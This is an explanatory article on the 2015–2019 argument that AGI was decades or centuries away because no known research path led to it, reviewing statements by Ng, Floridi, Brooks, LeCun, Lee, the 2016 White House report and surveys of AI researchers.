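# The argument that AGI is far off because no known research path leads to it

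## Artificial general intelligence and the state of AI in 2015

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical AI system at least as capable as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks. In 2015 no such system existed, and many leading AI researchers said they did not know how to build one. Over the next four years, a good number of them concluded from this that AGI must be many decades or even centuries away. How sound that conclusion was depends partly on the definition of AGI and on what AI systems could already do at the time.

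### Terms

The US government adopted almost the same definition in October 2016, in the White House report *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, reprinted the main passages in *White House submissions and report on AI safety*, along with some of the letters the public sent when the government asked for views. The White House contrasted general AI with narrow AI, which is built for one task or a small family of tasks. A chess program is narrow AI however well it plays, because its skill at chess doesn't help it with unrelated tasks such as preparing a tax return.

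Others define AGI differently. Mark Gubrud, who used the term as early as 1997, meant systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed" and that could replace human intelligence in nearly any industrial or military operation. OpenAI means "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) includes both definitions and cites a press report that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed to define AGI as systems that can generate at least $100 billion in profits. A system might pass an economic test years before or after it matched a person at every cognitive task, so two forecasters who give different dates for AGI may not disagree.

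These definitions all emphasize breadth. Ben Goertzel, who helped popularize the phrase "artificial general intelligence", credits it to his former colleague Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) reports that writers who prefer "AGI" to "human-level AI" widely agree that generality is the key feature. They disagree about how much generality is enough. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Morris and colleagues divided systems into narrow and general in 2023, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected in 2025 that generality comes in degrees and proposed five levels. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), from Google DeepMind, offers another framework because it finds that researchers still lack an empirical basis for communicating their progress. No agreed test could therefore settle a claim made in 2015 that AGI was a century off.

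Superintelligence goes beyond AGI. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom defines it as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest, which excludes chess computers. Some writers expect superintelligence to follow quickly once AGI exists, because a machine as able as a good AI researcher could design a better machine, which could then design a better one again. This process is called an "intelligence explosion". Someone could believe that AGI is near and still reject the idea of an intelligence explosion.

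Sentience, the capacity to feel or to have experiences, is separate from all of these. *Defining AI Agents* adopts an account from Morris and colleagues that defines AGI by which tasks a system can do and how well, regardless of its internal process, so AGI does not require consciousness. People often conflated the two in public discussion. The US Chamber of Commerce told the White House in 2016 that fears of rogue AI rest on the idea that machines could obtain "sentience". In an interview of early 2015, Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, a journalist asked Andrew Ng, then at the Chinese search company Baidu, whether he foresaw sentient AI in 40 years. Ng replied that *human-level* AI would need "significantly different algorithms and ideas than we have now". A little earlier he had said that he saw no path for the software of the time to "turn evil", and that most people he talked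 to did not think they were on the path to consciousness either. Ng was thus describing missing paths to human-level ability, consciousness and malice in the same short conversation. Only the remark about human-level ability bears on when AGI will arrive, because AGI could be close even if nobody knows how to make a machine feel.

### What deep learning could do

The excitement about AI in 2015 was about deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers on large amounts of data. A neural network is a program made of simple connected units, and adjustable numbers called weights determine what it does. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015), three of the researchers who had done most to develop the method, described it that May in a review for the journal *Nature*. When a network processes a photograph, its first layer typically detects edges, the next detects arrangements of edges, and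 later ones combine these into parts of familiar objects. The network learns these features from data instead of having engineers design them, and the general-purpose learning procedure works much the same way for sound or text.

The most common form of the procedure was supervised learning, which means training on examples that people have labelled with the right answer. LeCun and colleagues give the example of a network trained on a large set of labelled pictures of houses, cars, people and pets. For each picture, the network produces a score for every category. At first the scores are mostly wrong. A formula measures how far they are from the desired scores. For every weight, the training program works out whether a tiny increase would make this error larger or smaller, then shifts the weight in the direction that reduces it. It repeats this over many small batches of pictures until the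 average error stops falling. The researchers then test the network on new pictures to check that it has not merely memorised its examples. A typical system of the time might have had hundreds of millions of weights and as many labelled examples.

By 2015, deep networks had broken records in image and speech recognition, and Android phones had been using them for speech since at least 2012. They also beat other methods at predicting the activity of possible drug molecules. For language, LeCun and colleagues reported "extremely promising results" in question answering and translation, a more cautious phrase than the one they used for images. Ng told Splinter that systems translating between English and Chinese had been trained on more parallel text than any human could read in a lifetime, yet were still far worse translators than people who had seen a fraction of it. He took this as a sign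 that people learn by a very different algorithm.

The other limit was that each system did one job. A network trained to tell dog breeds apart could not transcribe phone calls. A team that needed transcription had to gather new labelled data and train again. Applying what a system has learned on one task to another is called transfer learning. In 2015 it worked to a modest extent between related tasks, and researchers who advised the White House the following year named it more often than any other technical challenge on the way to AGI.

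Labels were also expensive. Ng wrote in *Is AI an existential threat to humanity?*, an answer on Quora, that almost all the economic value of deep learning still came from supervised learning, which was held back by the supply of labelled data. Self-supervised learning does without labels by having a system predict parts of its data from other parts, for example the next word of a text from the words before it. In 2015 people mostly used the broader term unsupervised learning. Ng found unsupervised learning exciting because there is so much more unlabelled data. He wrote that everyone hoped for a breakthrough, "but none of us can predict when there will be one".

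Learning without labels had helped to start the deep learning boom. In the late 1990s most of the field had given up on neural networks. LeCun and colleagues recall that people widely thought it infeasible to learn useful layers of features with little prior knowledge, and commonly believed that training would get stuck in poor solutions, a problem that proved rare in practice with large networks. Around 2006 a small group revived interest by first training each layer, without labels, to reconstruct the activity of the layer below. By 2009 this "pre-training" had produced a record in speech recognition. Researchers then found that they could skip it if they had enough labelled data, and supervised learning took over. The specialists of 2015 had therefore seen a confident judgement about what could not work overturned within about a decade, and had also seen pre-training, their own favoured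 remedy, become mostly unnecessary.

### Warnings and the press

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), with help from Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, led reporters to ask computer scientists about the next century. The book argued that a machine more intelligent than people could endanger all of humanity. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) calls it a dense meditation, but it became a *New York Times* best-seller. On 3 August 2014 Musk recommended it on Twitter and added that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes* (Pasick, 2014) also quotes his follow-up, in which he hoped that humanity was not just "the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence" (a boot loader is a small program that starts a larger one). Thousands of people shared the first message or marked it as a favourite,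 according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Elon Musk*. That autumn he called for regulation and, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Will the machines take over*, said that HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, would be "like a puppy dog" compared with what was possible.

In December the physicist Stephen Hawking joined in when a reporter asked him about an upgrade to the system he used to speak. "The development of full artificial intelligence could spell the end of the human race," he said in the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*.

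Neither Musk in his messages nor Hawking in his remarks to the BBC gave a date. The people who replied to them brought up timing, because "not for a very long time" is a natural thing to say to someone who is frightened. Journalists and press offices asked specialists to comment. Imperial College London published a response to Hawking from Murray Shanahan, one of its professors, and the interviewer from Splinter asked Ng about Musk's and Hawking's warnings. The BBC had already asked Rollo Carpenter, who wrote the chatbot Cleverbot. He said that people were a long way from having the computing power or the algorithms for full AI, but he still expected it within the next few decades.

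Many researchers resented the discussion of superintelligence. Stephen Smith, replying to the White House in 2016 for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, wrote that most AI researchers doubted the prospects of superintelligence as Bostrom presented it, and that the commentary came from "prominent individuals from non-AI disciplines". Sven Koenig, writing for another professional body, complained of "celebrity non-experts" and worried that exaggerated belief in AI would lead to disappointment and a backlash against research.

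### The founders' forecasts

In 1957 Herbert Simon gave a lecture he had written with Allen Newell, a fellow founder of AI research. He said there were now "machines that think, that learn, and that create", and that in "a visible future" they would handle the same range of problems as the human mind. The journal *Operations Research* published the text in January–February 1958, according to Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020). Simon also predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty years for one to beat the champion. Marvin Minsky, another founder, wrote in 1967 that "within a generation" the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". By 1982 he was calling it one of the hardest problems science had ever undertaken, according to American Heritage (2001).

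The early optimism about AI was a little less foolish than its reputation. Luke Muehlhauser (2016) reviewed the original texts for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grantmaker, and found that later writers had exaggerated some of it. In the most extravagant quotation, published in *Life* magazine in 1970, Minsky promised a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, but he denied ever having said it. Not everyone shared the optimism, either. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 42% put human-level machines more than 50 years away. Claude Shannon, the father of information theory, had written in 1963 that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", judging from the machines of the time and from how hard it was to program anything general. He reasoned much as the sceptics of 2015 would, and he was right about the decades that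 followed.

Still, the failure of the early forecasts "stuck with the field", in Muehlhauser's words. After about 1973, few experts talked of human-level AI as a medium-term prospect. In 1984, when programs that imitated specialists' decisions were attracting heavy investment, senior researchers held a panel to warn of an "AI winter", a collapse of interest and funding once people saw that the promises were empty. A researcher who gave a journalist a short timeline in 2015 knew that earlier researchers had done the same and been wrong. This was a fair reason for caution but gave little basis for statistics, since only five of the 65 published forecasts that Muehlhauser examined came from the earliest AI scientists.

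John McCarthy, who had founded Stanford's AI project, drew a different lesson from the disappointment. He said in 1977 that AI needed "conceptual breakthroughs", specifically "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first. He estimated that it would take five to 500 years. He thought the decisive ideas were missing and concluded that he could not say when they would come.

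### What a known path can mean

Researchers who saw no path to AGI rarely explained what a path would look like, and the phrase covers claims of very different strength.

In the strict sense, a known path is a set of steps that a team could start to follow now. Engineers have one for building a bridge somewhat longer than the last, and need only money and labour to carry it out. In 2015 nobody had such a path to AGI, and hardly anyone claimed to.

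More loosely, a path can be a list of what today's systems lack. People can work on each item even though they cannot say when any of it will be finished. Ng named one such item, learning without labels. When White House staff asked researchers in 2016 which milestones would show that AGI was approaching, some named particular unsolved problems, especially transfer learning. Others expected progress to come from merging AI's separate methods into one general-purpose method. Manuel Beltran of Boeing thought the path to greater brain emulation, the imitation of a brain in software, was "pretty well set". In this looser sense, the field had several candidate paths but no agreement about which of them, if any, was complete.

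Finally, a path can be a method that keeps improving as people put more resources into it. LeCun and colleagues expected many more successes from deep learning because it needs little engineering by hand and so can take advantage of more data and more compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training or running a model. Improving a model by increasing these resources, while keeping its basic design much the same, is called scaling, and researchers later fitted formulas to it, known as scaling laws. Some of the White House's advisers similarly pictured narrow systems gradually broadening until a single one could manage loosely structured work such as keeping a house clean. Researchers on this kind of path can add resources and see how much the method improves, without first listing which parts are missing. But LeCun and colleagues were writing about the near future and did not claim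 that their method would end in AGI, so in 2015 nobody could point to it as a path known to lead there.

Barack Obama told *Wired* in 2016 that it would be prudent to think about benchmarks for general intelligence, so that people could see it coming over three decades, or five, and work out what to do. His plan depends on a path to AGI becoming visible long before anyone reaches the end of it. Many leaders of the field assumed the same when they made what can be called the no-path argument, which holds that AGI is many decades or centuries away because nobody knows a research path that leads to it.

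## What AI leaders said between 2015 and 2019

AI leaders usually made the no-path argument as a reason for calm when a journalist asked about killer robots or a government asked whether AI needed new rules. Their answers therefore mix several claims: that nobody knows how to build AGI, that AGI is far off, that *dangerous* AI is far off, and that nobody can do anything useful about the danger yet. Their exact words matter because when they said something was centuries away, they usually meant something other than AGI.

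### Andrew Ng and the overpopulation of Mars

In early 2015, a journalist from Splinter asked Ng whether he foresaw sentient AI in 40 years. Ng replied that human-level AI needed new algorithms and ideas. The journalist wrote that Ng "didn't actually answer the question", which is fair, because Ng said what was missing but did not estimate when anyone would find it.

Elsewhere in the conversation, Ng said that some AI might turn evil "maybe hundreds of years from now, maybe thousands of years from now", but that he didn't know. He said he didn't work on preventing this for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. In a few hundred years, he said, there may be a crowded, polluted colony on Mars, and someone might ask how he could not care about the people dying there, but "it's just not productive to work on that right now".

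Ng's comparison makes AGI seem far off because a crowded Mars is far off. People would have to land there, settle, and have a great many children, and we can roughly estimate how long each step would take. Ng had no such list of steps for AI. He knew that the algorithms of 2015 fell short of human abilities, but he didn't know how many ideas were needed to close the gap or how long they would take to find.

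Ng came closest to giving a date for AGI in a remark about art. When a journalist hoped that creative workers would be safe from automation, Ng answered that computers would eventually be creative, though it "might be hundreds of years from now". A system that matched people at every cognitive task would have to be creative, so if creativity takes centuries, AGI will too. But Ng said only that it might take that long, and he was talking about creativity rather than AGI.

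Ng reused the Mars comparison for years. In his Quora answer, he wrote that "we haven't even landed on the planet yet" and that he saw no realistic path to AI threatening humanity. He gave no number of years there, consistent with his admission in the same answer that nobody could predict the next breakthrough. The Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Andrew Ng* (2017), a write-up of a talk he gave at Stanford, quotes him as saying there was "no clear path to how AI can become sentient". The figure of hundreds or thousands of years also appears there, in the school's paraphrase, and refers to sentience. Over about two years, Ng described a lack of paths to evil AI, AI that threatens humanity, sentience and human-level ability. He spoke of centuries for evil and sentience, and possibly a few centuries for creativity.

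### Floridi and Brooks against the alarm

Luciano Floridi, a philosopher at Oxford, made the argument in its simplest form in *Should we be afraid of AI?* (Floridi, 2016). The online magazine *Aeon* published the essay that May, when Hawking's and Musk's warnings were still in the news. Floridi compared the future of AI to a dark room in an unknown building. A person who walks in might panic about monsters, or might turn on the light to avoid bumping into the furniture. He traced the monsters to the mathematician I. J. Good, who had described an intelligence explosion in the 1960s. His example of the furniture was Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft had released on Twitter that March. Tay was supposed to get smarter by talking to people, but Microsoft withdrew it after 16 hours because it had begun to repeat Nazi slogans and other abuse that users sent it. The essay compares Tay to kitchen paper,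 which soaks up whatever touches it.

In his central passage, Floridi called true AI logically possible but "utterly implausible". His reason was that "we have no idea how we might begin to engineer it", partly because people understand so little about their own brains. From this he concluded that "we should not lose sleep" over the appearance of an ultraintelligent machine. He named no date or span of years.

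Engineers may not need to understand the brain before they can match it. Yann LeCun took nearly this view in a 2019 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, saying of the brain, "We don't know how, but we know it works." He knew that the brain is a large network that learns by changing its connections, and this was enough to tell him which direction to take. He went on to build networks that, according to the textbooks he had read, should not have worked, because they had far too many adjustable numbers for the amount of data and nothing guaranteed that training would reach a good solution. Researchers got these networks to work without a theory of the brain and largely without a theory of the networks themselves.

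Floridi's "true AI" also requires more than AGI does. He illustrated it with film characters such as HAL 9000, C-3PO and Samantha, the operating system in *Her*. In his *Financial Times* column *Humans have nothing to fear from intelligent machines*, he objected that computers have no understanding, no consciousness and no intuitions, and lack the intelligence "even of a mouse". Some of these objections concern whether a machine could have a mental life, which is separate from which tasks it could do. He agreed with Hawking that full AI could end the human race, and added that the Four Horsemen of the Apocalypse could too. He also made fun of people who were certain that true AI was impossible, whom he called "AItheists". He thought them as mistaken as the believers, whom he called the Church of Singularitarians.

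Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who had run MIT's AI laboratory, wrote an essay on 2 September 2017, the day he read a news story that robots would take half of all jobs within 10 to 20 years. People had "no real idea yet" how to build AGI, he wrote, and he described some of the evidence that had convinced him (Brooks, 2017). He said AGI research was mostly stuck on the problems of reasoning and common sense that had held up AI for at least fifty years. Two neighbouring fields that he had worked in, artificial life and the simulation of adaptive behaviour, had got some way towards complete artificial creatures in the 1980s and 1990s but had then stalled. He also said that no program could understand a page of computer code as well as a student could after a month of a first programming course. This last point was about the intelligence explosion, because a machine would need to understand code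 to rewrite its own.

Brooks concluded from this that people were "far, far further away" from understanding how to build AGI than many pundits claimed, though he gave no numerical estimate. He believed AGI was possible in principle, and said he would never have gone into the field otherwise. But he thought that "perhaps we humans are just not smart enough" to work out how to build it, in which case it might never be built.

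The essay does mention a "couple of centuries", but about copying brains. Brooks advised anyone who hoped to upload their mind to a computer to put off dying for that long. His reason was the slow progress on the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons and some 7,000 connections. Biologists had known its complete wiring for about thirty years and hundreds of people had studied it, but OpenWorm, a project to simulate the worm from the bottom up, estimated that it was less than halfway there. A human brain has around 100 billion neurons. Brooks's inference is fair for simulating a brain neuron by neuron, but it is weak evidence about AGI by other methods, and researchers were not copying individual neurons to build AI systems such as speech recognisers.

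Brooks also used the lack of a known path to AGI to argue against predictions of danger. If Isaac Newton were shown a smartphone, he would not understand how it worked, so he would not know its limits. He might guess that it could run forever without charging or turn lead into gold. Brooks thought people were in the same position with AGI. Nobody knew how to build it, so nobody knew its limits, and in arguments it "quickly becomes magical". This is a good reason to distrust confident claims about what AGI will do, and an equally good reason to distrust confident claims about when it will come. Brooks partly admitted this. He quoted the science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke's rule that an elderly scientist who declares something impossible is very probably wrong, and said he should perhaps be wary of it himself. He also expected people to underestimate AI in the long run, though he wrote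 that "the question is how long is the long term".

### The White House report

The argument reached government policy in the United States. In June 2016 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked the public for views on AI and received 161 responses. It also helped run five public workshops. The National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across the federal government, used the results in *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, issued on 12 October 2016.

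The council wrote that attempts to reach general AI by expanding narrow AI "have made little headway over many decades of research". It explained in a footnote that each narrow application had seemed to need its own methods, so nobody had managed to take a solution to one problem and generalise it. The council reported, and agreed with, a consensus among private-sector experts that general AI "will not be achieved for at least decades". In the covering letter, President Obama's science adviser John Holdren and his chief technology officer Megan Smith wrote that it was "very unlikely" that machines would show broad, human-level intelligence in the next 20 years, which means before late 2036.

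This is the only statement from the period discussed here that gives a number of years for AGI. The estimate is modest, but calling it a "consensus" was less cautious, since another footnote says expert opinion on when AGI would arrive ranged "from 2030 to centuries from now". Some experts therefore expected it within 14 years. The same footnote mentions Simon's failed prediction about chess and similar promises about machine translation, and cautions against treating success at one task as a sign of general ability.

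The council also had evidence that experts had underestimated progress. It noted that the pace of improvement since about 2010 had surprised them. In a well-known image recognition contest, where people make errors 5% of the time, the best system's error rate fell from 26% in 2011 to 3.5% in 2015. The success of very large networks had also "come as a surprise to some experts". The council didn't mention these surprises in its footnote on the failed forecasts of the 1950s, although they concerned the method that was driving the field when the council wrote.

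The council concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligent AI "should have little impact" on policy. Its main reason was that the right policies for the near and medium term were almost exactly the same whether or not the fears were justified. It said the way to prepare for speculative risks was to deal with the security, privacy and safety problems that AI already had, while also paying for some research on longer-term capabilities and how to manage them. Someone who expected AGI in 2035 could have accepted most of this. Obama made similar points to *Wired*, in remarks that MIRI reprinted. He said general AI was still "a reasonably long way away", and when he mentioned three decades or five, he added "if ever". He had told his national security team to worry more about nearer threats.

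The professional societies had written to OSTP in the summer. Smith, writing for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, which had over 3,000 members, gave no date for AGI or superintelligence. But Smith wrote that computers still lacked broad common sense, which neither supervised learning nor large databases of hand-entered facts had supplied. Koenig, writing for the AI group of the Association for Computing Machinery, the largest computing society in the world, told OSTP that AI worked well only in specialised domains and that superhuman, broadly intelligent behaviour "is decades away and might never be realized". Strictly, this is about superintelligence, and AGI could come earlier.

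Policy groups made the same point. William Rinehart of the American Action Forum, a think tank that favours light regulation, wrote that the kind of AI seen in films was far beyond current technology and "may never be achieved". Ryan Hagemann of the Niskanen Center, another think tank, thought AGI "unlikely to materialize in the near-term". Neither offered an argument for the timing. Other respondents accepted a long timeline but drew a different conclusion from it. Ian Goodfellow, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that "over the very long term" people would need AI systems that understand and share their users' values, so he asked for public funding to let researchers start early.

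### LeCun's mountains and Lee's breakthroughs

In April 2017 Yann LeCun, who was running AI research at Facebook, told the *Wall Street Journal* that researchers were decades from machines that could match human intelligence (Castellanos, 2017, *Facebook AI Chief Yann LeCun Says Machines Are Decades Away*). "We're still quite far from building artificial general intelligence," he said, adding that superhuman AI was even further off.

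Two years later he would not give even that rough figure. In *Yann LeCun*, a clip from the AI Podcast, Fridman asked him what it would take to build the system in *Her*. LeCun said it was "still way out of reach". He could name the first two obstacles but did not know how many came after them. Researchers could see the first mountain they had to climb, he said, "but we don't know if there are 50 mountains behind it or not". He thought this explained why earlier researchers had been too optimistic. Newell and Simon had called one of their programs the General Problem Solver, then discovered that the work it had to do grew exponentially with the size of the problem, which made it useless for anything practical.

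LeCun thought the first problem to solve was self-supervised learning, in which machines would learn how the world works mostly by watching it, as babies do. A baby can tell living things from objects at two or three months, and at about four months can tell whether an object will fall. By eight or nine months it has learned that unsupported things drop, and it tests this by throwing toys off the high chair. A machine that had learned such a model of the world could predict the outcome of each action it might take. It would also need an objective, which measures how good or bad an outcome is, and a component that searches for the actions with the best predicted outcome. LeCun thought that these three parts together would make an autonomous intelligent system, and that a fault in any one of them would make the machine stupid in a different way.

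LeCun also said that a system that reasons needs a working memory it can consult again and again. Researchers had built networks with such memories, but when they tried to enlarge one to hold all of Wikipedia, it didn't quite work. Fridman asked whether the ability might emerge with size, since existing systems were so small. LeCun answered that it was not clear, and that "there's a need for new ideas there". He added that if he had precise ideas about how to do it, he and his colleagues would already be building it.

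LeCun did have a path in the looser sense, a list of missing parts that people could work on, but he didn't think the list was complete. In TNW's *How Facebook's Yann LeCun is charting a path to human-level artificial intelligence* (2020), he compared the obstacles to brick walls. He said researchers might break through the first in one, five, ten or twenty years, but there would probably be another behind it that nobody could see yet. Nobody knew how many walls stood between them and the intelligence of a rat, let alone a cat or a person. He also disliked the term AGI, because he didn't consider human intelligence general, and preferred to talk about human-level AI.

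Kai-Fu Lee worked from a similar list and reached a firmer conclusion. Lee, a former president of Google China, ran Sinovation Ventures, a Beijing firm that had invested in about 40 AI companies. His 2020 interview with Project Syndicate, *The Art of AI*, falls just outside the period but is one of the most complete versions of the argument. He said that there were no known algorithms for AGI, "nor is there a clear engineering route to get there". He thought it would take a string of breakthroughs, each at least as big as deep learning, to enable machines to learn across many domains and from few examples, understand language, reason with common sense and plan. Lee could not rule out these breakthroughs, but he believed that AGI was "still many decades away".

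Whether this follows depends on how often breakthroughs of that size come and whether each missing ability needs its own. If they come once in a generation and AGI needs five of them, Lee was being optimistic. If a single advance could supply several of the abilities, the wait might be short. Lee did not discuss either possibility. LeCun, who didn't know how many obstacles remained, declined to estimate how long AGI would take.

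### What each of them concluded

The speakers agreed on the premise more than on anything else.

| Speaker | What was missing | When AGI would come | What to do for now |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ng, to Splinter, 2015 | Very different algorithms and ideas | No date | Worry about jobs |
| Floridi, 2016 | Any idea how to begin | No date | Solve present problems |
| Koenig, to OSTP, 2016 | AI that works outside specialised domains | Decades or never, for superhuman AI | Educate the public and fund research |
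| National Science and Technology Council, 2016 | A way to expand narrow AI | At least decades | Deal with present risks and fund some long-term research |
| Brooks, 2017 | Any real idea how to build it | Much later than pundits claimed | Stop fearing things that will not happen |
| LeCun, to Castellanos, 2017, and TNW, 2020 | Self-supervised learning, then unknown obstacles | Decades (2017), unknown (2020) | Work on the first obstacle |
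| Lee, to Project Syndicate, 2020 | Algorithms, an engineering route, several breakthroughs | Many decades | Put existing AI to use |

Some of them made the full no-path argument, that AGI was far off because no known path led to it. They were the council, Koenig, Brooks, Lee and, in 2017, LeCun. Most of them also gave other reasons. The council and Brooks cited slow past progress, and Lee cited the number and size of the steps that remained.

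Others inferred only that the wait was unknown, a much weaker claim than that AGI was far off. LeCun held this view in 2019 and 2020, and Ng held it when he wrote that nobody could predict the next breakthrough. Someone who doesn't know whether one obstacle remains or fifty has to take seriously the possibility that there is only one. Neither man seems to have found this alarming, probably because both thought a long wait more likely, but their stated reasons don't rule out a short one.

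Some also concluded that nobody could do useful work on the dangers yet. Ng made this point in his remark about Mars, and LeCun made it more carefully to Fridman. When Fridman asked whether an AI system should keep some facts from its human operators, LeCun suggested building in a few fixed rules, like the oath that doctors take, but said that such questions weren't really worth asking yet. Until researchers had "some idea" of the design of a fully autonomous intelligent system, choosing its objectives was "a little too abstract". If nobody can say what the machine will look like, preparation is hard whether it arrives in ten years or in two hundred, so the difficulty of preparing isn't evidence that the machine is far off. Ng conflated the difficulty with the distance in the interview with Splinter, when he said that evil AI was "just so far away that I don't know how to productively work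 on that".

None of these speakers plainly said that AGI was centuries away. Ng's figures of hundreds and thousands of years were for AI turning evil, and Brooks's couple of centuries was for simulating a brain. Ng's guess about creativity came closest, and the council mentioned centuries only as the far end of a range that other experts had given. Someone skimming the newspapers could easily have got a different impression, since "hundreds of years" is easier to remember than the event it referred to. The usual estimate for AGI was "decades", and nobody gave an upper limit, so "at least decades" would be correct whether AGI arrived in 2040 or 2400.

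### What the argument was for

People used the argument mainly to calm others down. Brooks began his essay by complaining of "hysteria". He praised a *New York Times* piece from the day before, in which Oren Etzioni, the head of the Allen Institute for AI, argued against treating AI as an existential threat. Etzioni had surveyed researchers on superintelligence in 2016. Lee told his interviewer that AGI was overhyped and "creates unnecessary fear among people". Koenig wanted to demystify AI for a public that had become afraid of it.

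They also wanted to redirect attention, most of them to a specific problem. Ng wrote that fear of evil AI was already leading policymakers to spend resources on "a phantom", and he said at Stanford that people were using the hype about evil AI to whitewash the much more serious problem of lost jobs. He wanted the government to pay unemployed people to study. Floridi wanted the smartest available technology to be used against environmental disasters, financial crises, crime, war and poverty, and he wanted everyone to share the benefits when AI disrupted millions of jobs. These problems were real, and the case for working on them did not depend on AGI being implausible or remote.

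Researchers also had their own work to protect. Smith told OSTP that governments should not curtail AI research "because of false perceptions of threat and potential dystopian futures". Koenig asked for more long-term funding in the same letter in which he played down superintelligence. Rinehart argued that because strong AI was remote, federal regulation was "hardly justifiable at this time". Several of the speakers worked for or invested in companies that stood to lose from public fear, but this shouldn't count for too much, because companies can also profit from the belief that their product is about to become all-powerful. Ng and Lee also did not play down AI in general. Ng compared it to electricity, and Lee expected its effects to be at least as large as those of the Industrial Revolution.

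Some people who doubted superintelligence still cared about AI safety. In the letter, Smith called for a new discipline of AI safety engineering and wrote that research on safer methods was "urgently needed", because people were already putting AI into systems where errors have severe consequences. At least one laboratory head had chosen to prepare early. According to Splinter's article on Ng, Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind with Legg, had made an AI ethics board a condition of selling the company to Google.

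Many of these statements also appealed to what other experts thought. Ng referred to "most of the people I talk to", Smith to "most AI researchers" and Koenig to "most experts". Smith and Koenig gave no figures. The council did cite a survey of researchers when it argued for monitoring expert opinion, in a passage that MIRI reprinted. Half of the respondents thought human-level AI was at least 50% likely by 2040, only 24 years after the council endorsed a consensus of "at least decades" in 2016.

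## What surveys of AI researchers found

Smith and Koenig appealed to majority opinion when they wrote to the White House, and other people measured that opinion by surveying researchers. Most of the researchers who answered agreed with the leaders that AGI was decades away, but their estimates depended heavily on how the question was worded. In 2016, the same group of researchers expected AGI within half a century under one wording and in more than a century under another.

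### Etzioni's poll of senior researchers

In March 2016 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) sent a single question to 193 of its fellows on Etzioni's behalf. Fellows are senior people, usually with at least ten years of significant work in AI. Etzioni quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when "we will achieve" it. Eighty fellows (41%) replied. None of them chose "in the next 10 years", 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years and 25% chose "never". These figures come from *Etzioni 2016 survey*, a summary by AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts.

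So 74 of the 80 fellows expected no superintelligence before about 2041, which supports what Smith had told the White House. But Etzioni did not ask about AGI, and a fellow could have expected AGI in 2035 and superintelligence ten years later. His third category, "more than 25 years", was also very wide. Some of the 54 fellows who chose it may have been thinking of 2045 and others of 2500.

Etzioni called 25 years "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and concluded that the experts did not see superintelligent AI as a threat. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Yale, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, objected in MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. Russell had answered "more than 25 years" in Etzioni's poll but was still worried, because he thought people should start on the problem well in advance. They pointed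 out that Etzioni had not asked anyone about threats, whereas Bostrom had. More than half of the most-cited AI researchers who answered Bostrom saw at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would turn out badly or catastrophically for humanity. Dafoe and Russell wrote that, by Etzioni's logic, people should also ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change.

Dafoe and Russell also noted that three quarters of the fellows expected superintelligence to arrive eventually, so Etzioni could have written the opposite headline from the same data. Etzioni responded that he agreed claims about AI risk needed data, and that on the remaining disagreements "time will tell". Dafoe and Russell were right about what the poll could support. It was decent evidence that senior researchers thought superintelligence was more than a generation away, but it didn't show whether they found it dangerous.

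### Two dates for nearly the same event

In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues asked about something closer to AGI. They contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences in 2015, and 352 (21%) answered in May and June 2016. They asked most respondents about "high-level machine intelligence", defined as machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This is more demanding than AGI, because a machine that matched people at every task would not qualify if it cost more to run. The combined forecast was a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence within 45 years, or by 2061, and a 10% chance within nine years.

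The 2061 date comes from an average, and no researcher in the survey necessarily believed in it. Each researcher supplied three points, such as a 10% chance in 15 years, a 50% chance in 40 and a 90% chance in 100. The team fitted a smooth curve through each person's points, averaged the curves, and read off the year in which the average reached 50%. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both the fitting and the averaging require judgement. Averaging also hides disagreement. Reviewing the results on his blog Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander noticed that several respondents were practically certain of human-level AI by 2035, while others gave it a 20% chance or less by 2100.

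Grace and colleagues asked a smaller group when all *occupations* would be fully automatable, meaning that for any occupation, someone could build machines to do the work better and more cheaply than people. The group's combined forecast reached a 50% probability only after about 120 years, around 2136.

The two questions describe almost the same event. A surgeon's job consists of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do the surgeon's whole job. Full automation should therefore become possible at about the same time as high-level machine intelligence, but the researchers put it some 75 years later.

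One explanation is that people answered carelessly or misunderstood the question. Alexander suspected some of this, because respondents thought AI research would be the last of the listed jobs to be automated, in about 80 years, and he could not see which other job would take another 40. The other explanation is that earlier questions influenced the answer. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports that in later rounds of the survey, before giving a date for full automation, people had to give dates for truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, then think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. They had therefore just been picturing the hardest case when they reached the general question. The survey team says it does not know what accounts for the gap.

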